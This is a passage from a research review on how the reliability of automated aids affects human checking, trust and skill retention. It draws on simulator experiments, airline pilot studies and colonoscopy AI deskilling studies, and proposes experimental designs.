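*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports the same pattern in an experiment with a version of the simulated life-support system from Manzey's laboratory in Berlin. The 24 engineering students first learned to find and manage faults by hand in a four-hour session. On another day they trained with an aid that sounded an alarm, diagnosed the fault and listed the actions to take. The experimenters warned all the students that the aid could fail. It missed two of the ten training faults for half the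 students and caught all ten for the other half.

The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It missed the tenth and thirteenth of the 14 faults in that period and misdiagnosed the fourteenth. The table shows the results for the 23 students who followed the instructions.

| | Misses in training | Warning only |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 19.1 | 14.4 |
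| Overlooked the first missed fault | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 18% | 22% |
| Relevant readings checked before accepting a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about three-quarters | about three-quarters |

Students who had experienced misses kept a closer watch while the aid was silent, and far fewer of them overlooked the first missed fault. But they checked its diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others, and they followed the wrong diagnosis just as often. If the misses had made them better at reading the system, they might also have caught the wrong diagnosis more often.

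The warned students also caught up after overlooking just one fault that the automation missed in the main session. On the next such fault, they did about as well as students who had experienced two misses in training. People are unlikely to learn much about diagnosing faults from a single case, but one case is enough to teach them that the automation can miss faults. The groups were small, though, and the percentages for the first missed fault correspond to about 2 of 11 students in one group and 8 of 10 in the other.

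Failures of diagnosis had the opposite effect in an earlier experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey. Trainees who had received wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been warned. But they did not check the system more often when the aid gave no alarm. People seem to judge alarms and diagnoses separately, even when both come from the same aid.

This is a serious limitation for an employer who hopes that failures will keep operators skilled. If an aid's only errors are missed faults, operators may learn to watch the gauges when it reports no fault but still accept whatever it reports about a fault.

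### One failure can change how people check

Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment alongside the one on degrees of automation to compare how people react to a first and a second failure. They gave 88 engineering students the most automated version of the aid. For half the students, the first diagnosis was wrong. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before making a mistake at the end of the session.

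Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with two of the 44 who had seen it fail once. The number of correct diagnoses in between made no significant difference, but there were only 11 errors in total, too few to rule out an effect.

People can regain trust in an aid after it fails and still keep checking it. In the longer sessions, students who saw an early failure trusted the aid much less afterwards, and their trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking did not slip back in the same way. Across the whole session, they looked at 97.4% of the readings needed to verify the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% among students who had seen no failure.

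The early failure probably taught these students little about the task, because they already knew how to diagnose the faults. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey explain in *Misuse of automation*, an earlier report of the same experiment, that only students who had passed a 45-minute test of finding faults by hand could take part.

The mistakes also look more like lapses of attention than gaps in knowledge. The experimenters stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and asked what the student had seen. Of the 11 students who accepted it, six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what the readings showed. Three remembered a nitrogen flow as normal when it had been much lower. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall everything they had checked.

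These results seem to conflict with a review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), which concludes that simple practice cannot overcome complacency and that training and instructions cannot prevent people from following an aid's mistakes. Much of the conflict disappears if direct experience of a failure affects people differently from warnings and ordinary practice. In the experiment with missed alarms, a warning alone left eight in ten students unprepared for the first miss. Direct experience led to fewer mistakes in both Berlin experiments but did not eliminate them, and it helped only with the kind of failure people had already experienced.

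### Steady failures and changing reliability

The timing of automation failures may matter as much as their number. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The automation's reliability stayed either high or low throughout for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

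After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people using automation whose reliability kept changing. The constant-reliability systems included one that failed often, so frequent failures alone do not seem to keep people checking. People may get used to a steady failure rate but check again when it changes.

When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and variations in the automation's reliability made no difference. They therefore knew how to recognise a malfunction, but they looked for one less when they had other work to do. A low detection score in a simulator with several tasks is therefore poor evidence that someone has lost a skill or never learned it.

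This finding also complicates the practice count, which treats every failure of a given machine as equally useful. If people stop noticing failures that come at a steady rate, they could get less practice from a machine that is 90% reliable every day than from one that is 99% reliable for most of the year and much less reliable for a few weeks. No experiment in this group checked this by testing people without the automation.

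### How people estimate a machine's reliability

*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) gives a fairly detailed account of how people learn an aid's reliability from its successes and failures. It compares eight mathematical models using data from three experiments with 240 students.

In those experiments, students classified ships on a map as one of six types. They gave their own answer first, then saw the aid's recommendation and accepted or rejected it. After learning the correct answer, they used a slider to rate how likely the aid was to be right next time. Each student did this 120 or 160 times. In most conditions the aid's reliability changed during the session without warning, for instance from 95% to 55%, or from 90% to 30% and back.

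The simplest successful model was the delta rule, which psychologists use to describe many kinds of learning:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one case moves the estimate. Suppose someone with a learning rate of 0.03 thinks an aid is 90% reliable. After a failure, the new estimate is 0.90 + 0.03 × (0 − 0.90), or 0.873. A success would have raised it only to 0.903. The failure moves the estimate nine times as far because it was much more surprising, even though the same rule applies to both.

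A single learning rate (α) could not fully explain the data. Students reacted strongly to the aid's latest result, as if α were high, but also kept a fairly stable view over dozens of cases, as if α were low. In the model that fitted best overall, a person keeps one estimate that changes slowly and another that changes fast, and normally goes by the slow one. When the two differ enough to suggest that the aid has changed, the person switches to the fast one.

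The next table shows an example using the average values for students who began with a 90% reliable aid. Their slow learning rate was 0.03, their fast rate was 0.35, and they switched when the estimates differed by more than 31 percentage points.

| Aid's latest result | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Gap (points) | Estimate the person uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any failure | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0 | 90.0% |
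| Wrong | 87.3% | 58.5% | 28.8 | 87.3% |
| Wrong again | 84.7% | 38.0% | 46.7 | 38.0% |
| Right | 85.1% | 59.7% | 25.4 | 85.1% |

One failure barely changes this person's opinion of the aid, but a second immediately afterwards lowers it sharply. A single success then restores most of it. These swings are an overreaction if the failures are unrelated, but they make more sense if failures tend to cluster, as they might after a cyberattack on the aid or a change in the weather.

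The model with two estimates fitted best in seven of the eight experimental conditions, but the best model differed between students. For 83% of them, one model clearly fitted better than the rest. Among these students, one of the two delta rules fitted best for between 26% and 61%, depending on the condition. Some students' answers showed no learning, and very few students behaved as though they gave equal weight to everything they had seen the aid do.

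This account helps explain why reliability in training had so little effect on the 40 people who later worked with a different system. Under the slow estimate, each new case reduces the influence of earlier ones by 3%, so a failure loses half its effect after 23 more cases and about 95% after 100. A person who trained with a poor system would soon judge the new one mostly on its own record. However, the effect of earlier cases sometimes lasts longer. Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, who collected some of the ship data, found in *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (2022) that a period of low reliability lowered people's later estimates.

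The delta rule has no term for skill at the task, so a student could judge the aid's reliability accurately and still classify ships poorly, or get better at classifying ships while misjudging the aid. In the ship experiments, students always answered first and then saw the correct answer, so they got the same practice whether the aid was right or wrong. On the job, an operator may attempt a case only after the aid has failed, which makes learning the task much harder to separate from learning how reliable the aid is.

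To learn how reliable an aid is, people also need a run of cases in which its reliability stays constant. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, an aid's reliability affected performance less when cases with different reliabilities came in random order than when each reliability had its own block.

High initial reliability may make later problems harder to spot. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* describes an experiment in which 60 people worked with aids that started out 75% or 90% reliable and then lost up to ten percentage points of reliability without notice. When the drop was small, people were less likely to report a problem with the aid that had started at 90%. Yet a five-point drop from 90% should be easier to notice, because it raises the expected number of errors in 100 cases from 10 to 15, which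 stands out more from chance variation than a rise from 25 to 30. People who started with the better aid may have been watching less closely, or they may have been more reluctant to report a problem.

### Whether checking builds skill

Failures could still teach the task indirectly, by making operators check more often and so practise reading the gauges.

People check an automated aid less as it becomes more reliable. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined results from earlier experiments to estimate how closely people's behaviour tracks the quality of an aid's alarms and silences. A slope of 1 would mean that a ten-point improvement in the aid raised people's unchecked acceptance of it by ten points. The slope for unchecked acceptance was 0.74 for alarms and 0.89 for silences. The slope for checking was −0.52 for alarms and −0.90 for silences, though the difference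 between these two was not quite significant (p = 0.08).

These slopes can be used to estimate roughly how much practice the original count left out. At the plant with 1,000 cases a year, a drop in the aid's reliability from 99% to 90% gives the operator 90 more failures to deal with. If the slope of −0.90 applies to all 1,000 cases, the operator also checks about 81 more of them. Checking could then add nearly as much practice as the failures, if operators learn as much from a check as from doing a case by hand. The slope comes from laboratory tasks, though, and may not hold for aids that are almost never wrong.

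How much people check also depends on the effort involved. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes models of monitoring in which people weigh the expected value of information against the time and effort needed to get it. For example, if a wrong diagnosis wastes ten minutes and a check that always reveals it takes one minute, checking saves time on average when the aid is wrong in more than one case in ten. If the check takes ten seconds, it saves time when the aid is wrong in more than one case in 60. Two operators with the same opinion of an aid may therefore get very different amounts of practice because one has a display that makes checking faster.

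In *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation*, Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014) gave four groups an alarm system that missed some events and was 68.75%, 75%, 87.5% or 93.75% reliable. All four groups performed better than a fifth group without alarms, and the group with the most reliable alarms performed best. People with the least reliable alarms had to put more attention into monitoring, and did relatively worse on another task they did at the same time. If checking teaches people the task, this group should have learned more than the others with alarms. A final test without alarms could have shown whether it did.

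The best evidence that checking maintains a skill is indirect and comes from Manzey and colleagues' experiment on degrees of automation. Students who checked their aid thoroughly got faster at diagnosing faults by hand. They improved about as much as students who had worked by hand throughout, even though the aids had erred only once. Checking may therefore have had the effect that the practice argument attributes to failures. Confirming this would require another group that used the same aid without checking it.

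Other results suggest that some checking teaches very little. Students who opened every necessary reading but couldn't say what it showed were hardly practising diagnosis. People also check where the automation directs them. Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, using simulated air traffic control with 192 participants. One aid highlighted pairs of aircraft that might come too close, and another resolved these conflicts itself. Some participants had one aid and others had both, and the automation failed only once.

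When only the conflict-resolution aid failed, people with working highlights noticed 23.6 seconds sooner than people without them, and their miss rate was eight percentage points lower. When both aids failed on the same conflict, the miss rate was 15 points higher than among people who had never had highlights. It was 42 points higher among people who had only the highlighting aid when it failed.

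Participants had apparently learned to check the highlights instead of searching the whole display. This was efficient as long as the highlights were right, but it gave them little practice at finding conflicts that were not highlighted. The experiment measured detection of one failure while the automation was running, so it does not show whether their skill had declined.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

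An experiment that trains people with aids of different reliabilities and then tests them without the aid would need two more features to settle whether failures teach the task. Its participants would have to be real beginners, unlike the Berlin students, who had already learned to find faults by hand before they used an aid. It would also have to separate the effect of experiencing a failure from the effect of the practice that comes with it.

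The first part could compare aids that are 60%, 80%, 90%, 99% and 100% reliable with no aid at all. Every group would see the same 400 cases, so differences between groups could not come from some having seen more of the plant. Operators would receive the correct answer after each case. The aids would make 160, 80, 40, 4 and 0 errors, split in the same proportion between misses, false alarms and wrong diagnoses where the numbers allowed.

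The second part could take the 40 cases on which the 90% reliable aid fails and vary what happens on them.

| Group | What happens on the 40 cases | Cases done by hand | Reason to distrust the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | The aid errs and the trainee has to catch it | Up to 40 | Yes |
| Announced outages | The aid says it is unavailable | 40 | Little |
| Errors shown | The aid errs and the screen corrects it at once | 0 | Yes |
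| Perfect aid | The aid is right | 0 | No |

If hands-on practice builds skill, trainees with announced outages should do at least as well when working alone as those who have to catch errors, and both groups should do better than the other two. If wariness builds skill by making people check the remaining 360 cases more carefully, trainees who have to catch errors should do better than those with announced outages, and trainees who see errors corrected for them should do better than those with a perfect aid. If trainees learn only about the machine from failures, both groups that see errors should check more than the group with the perfect aid, but those who see errors corrected for them should do no better than that group when working alone.

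During the last 50 training cases, the experimenters would record which readings trainees opened and ask them to estimate the aid's reliability. They would then test trainees without the aid on new faults, including kinds that the aid had often got wrong. Measuring checking during training avoids giving trainees extra practice before the test.

Half of each group would take the immediate unaided test, and everyone would take one a month later. Comparing the two halves' scores on the later test would show how much people had learned from taking the first.

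The group with the 99% reliable aid would be the hardest to study because its trainees would see only four errors in 400 cases, and their results could depend heavily on which four. The experimenters could give different trainees different errors, but they would then need many more people in that group to find out whether trainees learn anything from four errors that they would not learn with a perfect aid.

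## Do experienced professionals lose skill when automation rarely fails?

Pilots and doctors who learned their jobs without automation have skills that a beginner might never acquire, but they can forget them. Some skills may fade much faster than others. The most direct evidence of how well professionals can work without automation comes from several studies that tested experienced people with it switched off.

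None of these studies varied how often the automation failed. They compared people who practised more with people who practised less, or the same people before and after automation. They can show whether skills fade when a machine takes over the work, but not whether skills fade more with a machine that fails once a year than with one that fails once a week.

### Airline pilots without their automation

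*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and guides it along a programmed route. All 16 had learned early in their careers to fly from the basic instruments. Only two still switched off all the automation at least sometimes to stay in practice, and none still practised navigating without the computer.

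The researchers first tested how well the pilots could read the instruments and handle the controls. Each pilot flew an arrival with the autopilot, then by hand with a display showing which way to steer, and by hand from the basic instruments alone. Using only the basic instruments, the pilots left one of 48 assigned courses, missed seven of 48 speeds by more than 10 knots and missed five of 48 altitudes by more than 300 feet. With the autopilot, they left no courses and missed four speeds and one altitude by those margins. The differences were not statistically significant.

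Pilots had more trouble when they had to abandon a landing and climb away. They did this by hand both with and without the steering display, and missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one condition and two of 32 in the other. The paper's table lists the 12 misses under flying without the display, which would suggest that the pilots had lost some skill at reading instruments, but its text lists them under flying with the display.

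The pilots then navigated without the computer, using radio beacons and a chart.

| Task | Significant errors |
|---|---|
| Tune a beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Keep to assigned speeds | 0 of 32 |
| Keep to assigned altitudes | 5 of 32 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
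| Fly the correct heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot made none of these errors. Nearly all the pilots could still operate the radio equipment, but many lost track of where the aircraft was or what they had to do next. Four pilots read an altitude on the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it.

The pilots also had trouble diagnosing faults. The researchers secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and made some instruments give wrong readings. When a pilot's altimeter lagged behind the true altitude, all 16 commented that something was wrong, but five did not compare it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 pilots followed the readings until the stall warning went off. Half of the 16 sorted out the problem after at most two warnings,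 while the others had between four and 13.

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. They were thinking about something else 20% of the time when the computer was navigating, and 5% of the time when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and had more stall warnings in the airspeed test (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their navigation skills if they follow what the computer is doing, and lose them if they don't. If so, reliability could affect skill indirectly, because people pay less attention to a machine that seldom fails.

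The correlations only weakly support this explanation. With 16 pilots, the 95% confidence interval for the first correlation runs from about 0.1 to 0.8. Also, pilots who daydreamed in the simulator may have made mistakes because they were distracted that day, rather than because they had lost skill over the years.

Casner and colleagues also had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that had flown without flight management computers, so they could not tell how many of the errors came from lost skill. Most of the pilots had never flown to the airport in the test, and the copilot had instructions not to point out mistakes, although a colleague on a real flight would.

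### Why other studies found worse manual flying

Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, reached a less reassuring conclusion about manual control. They had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand using basic instruments, and compared short-haul with long-haul pilots and captains with first officers. Long-haul pilots followed the approach path less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent flying practice predicted precision better than total experience did.

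The two studies may disagree mainly because they measured different things. Casner and colleagues counted a course error only when the needle showing the aircraft's position relative to its course reached its limit. Haslbeck and Hörmann measured how far pilots strayed from the path, including small deviations. A pilot who let the needle move halfway to its limit would make no error by the first measure but score poorly on the second, so pilots may become less precise long before they become unsafe.

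The samples also differed. Casner and colleagues tested 16 volunteers, who may have been more confident than average in their manual flying and who all flew the same type of aircraft. With so few pilots and no comparison group, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate loss of precision.

However, the comparison of fleets does not isolate the effect of automation. *Flying the Needles* describes concern about long-haul crews because they make only a few flights a month and use automation heavily. Short-haul airliners are highly automated too, so the study mostly compares pilots who land often with pilots who rarely land. It is good evidence that fine control depends on recent practice, but it doesn't show how much the autopilot reduced that practice.

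Two other studies suggest that manual flying suffers. In *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014) gave 57 Airbus pilots a 45-minute simulated approach and landing, and found that their level of practice and training had a significant effect. In *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), 30 airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation, and their performance fell below the standard for an airline transport pilot's certificate. That would indicate lost skill in any pilot who had once met the standard.

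### Air France 447

The airspeed failure from the simulator sometimes happens in real flights. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of an Air France Airbus A330 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. The crew did not recover from the stall, and all 228 people on board died.

The 2012 final report by France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, listed several contributing factors. One was that the crew who had to take over had no training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed there.

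The accident shows that a brief failure of normally reliable equipment can lead to disaster when a crew has not practised for it. It does not show that these pilots had lost a skill, because the BEA found that they had never received the relevant training. One accident also cannot show how often crews fail, and other crews had kept control after losing their airspeed readings in similar aircraft. In the simulator, 14 of Casner and colleagues' 16 pilots correctly lowered the nose at the first stall warning, although they were not flying at high altitude over an ocean at night.

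### How fast unused skills fade

Studies of people who stop practising altogether suggest how quickly skills might fade under highly reliable automation. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but had become much worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of the flight. Casner and colleagues found a similar pattern among pilots who had never stopped flying.

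In *Retention of Manual Control Skills in Multi-Axis Tracking Tasks*, Wijlens, Zaal and Pool (2020) measured the loss of manual control more closely. At Delft University of Technology, they trained 38 people with no experience of the task to keep a simulated aircraft at the right pitch and roll. Each practised for 100 runs of 90 seconds, two and a half hours in total. One group returned after six months, another after three and six months, and a third after two, four and six months.

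All three groups did worse at their first retest than at the end of training. But people who had been away for six months did not do significantly worse than those away for two or three. Wijlens and colleagues had expected skill to fade slowly at first and faster later. Their results suggest instead that most of the loss happens in the first couple of months.

The earlier equation for practice and forgetting also gives rapid early loss. If d is 0.6, the strength left by one practice session falls by about 91% between the first day and the sixtieth. The remaining strength then takes another four months to halve.

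If most of the skill loss comes within two months, an operator whose machine fails every six months may be only slightly less skilled at the next failure than one whose machine fails every two months. Making an already reliable machine even more reliable would then do little further harm to manual control. However, each group in the experiment had only about 13 people, which may have been too few to detect a real difference between two months and six.

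After two months away, people in the Delft experiment were back to their end-of-training level within five runs (less than eight minutes of practice). After three months, five runs were not enough. In general, people relearned the task faster than they had first learned it.

People forgot less of what they had learned more thoroughly. Their performance levelled off sooner in pitch than in roll, so they had more practice in pitch after mastering it and later lost less of that skill. This may be why veteran pilots retain control skills so well. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, also reports that pilots who have flown light aircraft extensively by hand often have stronger manual skills when they move to automated cockpits.

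Losses can be large over longer periods. In a 1998 meta-analysis of studies of people who had stopped using a trained skill, Arthur and colleagues found that the average loss ranged from almost nothing within a day of training to about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year. A loss that large would move a person of average skill to about the 8th percentile of the group they had trained with. This suggests that skill keeps declining after six months, although the studies of long gaps may have involved different tasks from the studies of short ones.

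Pilots and plant operators still do parts of their jobs while a machine does the rest, so they may lose less skill than people who stop doing the work completely. One experiment tested whether using an automated aid preserves a skill. Students with no flying experience learned to calculate headings, speeds and fuel with a circular slide rule, and trained until they answered every question in a practice test correctly. They then solved problems in five rounds, two weeks apart. Some used the slide rule every time, some alternated between it and an app that did the same calculations, and some used the app in the three middle rounds. All 46 who completed the experiment used the slide rule in the last round.

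| Group | People | Correct in first round | Correct in last round | Weeks since last use of slide rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide rule throughout | 18 | 70% | 50% | 2 |
| Alternating | 12 | 83% | 47% | 4 |
| App in the middle rounds | 16 | 77% | 37% | 8 |

The students who used the app in all three middle rounds lost 40 percentage points, significantly more than the 20 points lost by those who used the slide rule throughout. They also found the last round more demanding than the first.

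The app was therefore a poor substitute for practice, but the experiment doesn't show that using it was worse than doing nothing, because no group spent the same eight weeks without either the app or practice. The evidence of a difference between the two groups is also modest, because the group that used the app started with a higher score, and the final scores of 50% and 37% do not differ significantly on their own. The students received no feedback between rounds, so even those who kept practising had no way to correct a method they had partly forgotten. On the job, a pilot would probably notice some of these mistakes.

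### Colonoscopy after AI arrived

Some of the most discussed recent evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancer, commonly adenomas. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI aids mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

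Four Polish centres introduced such an aid in late 2021. It switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared unaided examinations done in about the three months before the aid arrived with those done in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 examinations after the aid arrived, when doctors were still getting used to it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

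Before the aid arrived, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found an adenoma in 145 of 648 unaided examinations (22.4%). This fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

The study's main weakness is that it did not randomly assign doctors to get the aid and had no comparison group of similar centres without it. Anything else that changed that winter could have lowered the detection rate. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* lists general trends over time, differences between patients, and the season as possible causes.

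The centres' workload increased during the study. In January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 of the examinations covered by the study in the three months after the aid arrived, compared with 795 in the three months before. Doctors who work faster may miss more growths, but the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took.

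The mix of patients also changed. The median age fell from 62 to 59, which would tend to lower detection, while the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which would tend to raise it. The researchers could adjust for these differences but not for characteristics they hadn't recorded, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

Detection was also lower than one would expect when the aid was switched on. Doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of aided examinations, compared with 28.4% of examinations before the aid was introduced, although this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. A heavier workload or a change in patients could have lowered detection both with and without the aid. The doctors may instead have lost skill, and the aid may have made up for only part of the loss.

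Much of the fall came from the five female doctors, whose unaided detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could easily be due to chance. If the women's rate had stayed the same, the overall rate would have fallen only to about 26.4%. There is no obvious reason why AI would affect women more. The doctors or centres with the highest rates at the start may have been having an unusually good few months.

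Even if the aid caused the fall, lack of practice probably doesn't explain it. In the three months after the aid arrived, the doctors did at least 648 unaided examinations, only about a fifth fewer than before. They had an average of 27.6 years of experience, so three months of slightly less practice should hardly affect them, according to both the power law and the experiments on forgetting.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that doctors came to rely on the aid and became less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which people moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they had AI. Doctors used to waiting for the aid's marks might search less thoroughly without it but still be able to recognise an adenoma when they looked at one. This change of habit could reverse quickly.

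In a 2025 letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues proposed that doctors with a reliable aid may spend less effort spotting growths and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. The Polish data are consistent with such a shift, since the average number of advanced adenomas found per unaided examination hardly changed (0.062 before AI exposure and 0.063 after). But these adenomas were too rare for the study to rule out a moderate loss. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors called the study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real.

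If the effect is real, trials that compare aided with unaided examinations may overstate how much AI helps. The Polish doctors did better with the aid (25.3%) than without it (22.4%) during the same period, but both rates were below their earlier unaided rate. Part of the apparent gain could therefore come from doctors doing worse on days without AI, which also weakens the comparison between gains and losses in Appiah's argument.

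### Later colonoscopy studies

A larger study in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured the share in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
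|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did significantly better with the aid. Their rate also looked higher after the aid was removed than before it was introduced, but this difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctors had done the examinations. The experienced doctors showed no significant change in either period.

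Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors who no longer had AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. If AI changes doctors' habits only while they are using it, both results could be right. The Norwegian study excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it would have missed a decline in finding them. The AI also did not improve the experienced doctors' results, so they may never have relied on it much.

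The Norwegian results do not rule out a loss as large as the one in Poland. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times their odds before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The lower end would correspond to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. This study had no randomised comparison group either, and the less experienced doctors had many months to improve for other reasons.

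Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) studied a Japanese centre that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms (*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*). Across 4,712 patients over three years, adenoma detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. Doctors who had started with high detection rates maintained or improved them when working without it. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this "a reassuring signal". But Pedersen and colleagues note that three years is long enough for doctors to improve through ordinary experience, which could hide a loss caused by AI.

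The Japanese data also raise doubts about the adenoma detection rate as a measure of skill. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the rooms without AI and 16 in the rooms with it, among equal numbers of patients. They suggest that the aid may distract doctors from serious growths by drawing attention to trivial ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's group argues that the numbers are small, and that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so doctors would hardly need AI to see them. The group thinks unmeasured differences between the patients are a more likely explanation.

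These studies leave open whether AI makes experienced doctors worse at colonoscopy. The Polish result could reflect a temporary change of habit, a busy winter or both. There is no good evidence yet of a lasting loss of skill in colonoscopy.

### Separating reliability from use

Reliability is hard to separate from use in real workplaces, because people use unreliable aids less. For *When AI Meets Expertise* (2026), Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues interviewed 13 Canadian doctors who had used a colonoscopy aid. Some studies cited in the paper found 26 or 27 false alarms per examination, most of them brief. Doctors said false alarms reduced their trust and took mental effort, and some switched the aid off. Most late-career doctors stopped using it altogether.

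Doctors might keep their skill when an aid gives many false alarms simply because they turn it off. Hospitals with worse aids would then show less loss of skill than hospitals with better ones, even if the doctors had learned nothing from the aids' errors.

To separate the two, researchers would have to control both how often people use the aid and how often it errs. They could do this without putting patients at risk by using recorded colonoscopies in which the adenomas are already known. They would randomly assign experienced doctors to five groups, all of which would look for adenomas in the same recordings for several months.

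| Group | Recordings with the aid on | Adenomas the aid marks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | – |
| 2 | Half | 90% |
| 3 | Half | 99% |
| 4 | All | 90% |
| 5 | All | 99% |

The aid would give the same number of false alarms in every group that had it, so only its misses would vary. The researchers would test every doctor unaided before the experiment, at the end and three months later. If only the amount of use matters, doctors who had the aid in every recording should lose more skill than those who had it in half, whichever version they used. If rare failures do additional harm, doctors with the 99% aid should lose more than those who used the 90% aid equally often. Eye tracking would show whether the doctors had stopped searching the parts of the picture that the aid left unmarked.

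Researchers can't use recordings to test how well a doctor moves the camera to expose hidden parts of the bowel. They could test this in real examinations when hospitals replace an aid with a version that misses fewer growths. They could randomly choose which hospitals switch first, keep the share of aided examinations the same everywhere, and compare how well doctors do on days without the aid.

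Such a trial would need about 820 unaided examinations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the one in Poland, from 28.4% to 22.4%. The difference between two good versions of an aid would probably be smaller. Detecting a difference of three percentage points would take about 3,400 examinations in each group, and more if detection rates varied widely between doctors.

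## Do the findings hold for people working with AI assistants?

Doctors who use a colonoscopy aid look for the same thing all day, with the aid either on or off. People who use an AI assistant such as ChatGPT decide when to ask, what to ask and how much of the work to hand over. An office worker who gets a wrong answer about tax may stop asking about tax but keep asking about spreadsheets, and so stay in practice at tax but not at spreadsheets.

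### How an AI assistant differs from an autopilot

Engineers decide in advance which parts of flying an autopilot can do, but the user of an AI assistant chooses how much to automate with each request, by asking for a hint, a second opinion or a finished answer. In the second experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 308 people could use the same chatbot for the same fraction problems. About 61% said they had used it mainly to get answers, 27% mainly for hints or clarification, and 12% not at all. A trial that compares people with and without AI therefore averages the effects of several degrees of automation.

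Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) point out in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* that developers write explicit rules for conventional automation, so the same input produces the same result. Most autopilots also switch off and return control to the pilot when conditions fall outside the normal range. An AI assistant takes over more of the thinking, such as recognising a pattern and choosing what to do about it. Macnamara and colleagues therefore expect people to lose more skill with AI assistants than with conventional automation, because unused thinking skills fade faster than physical ones.

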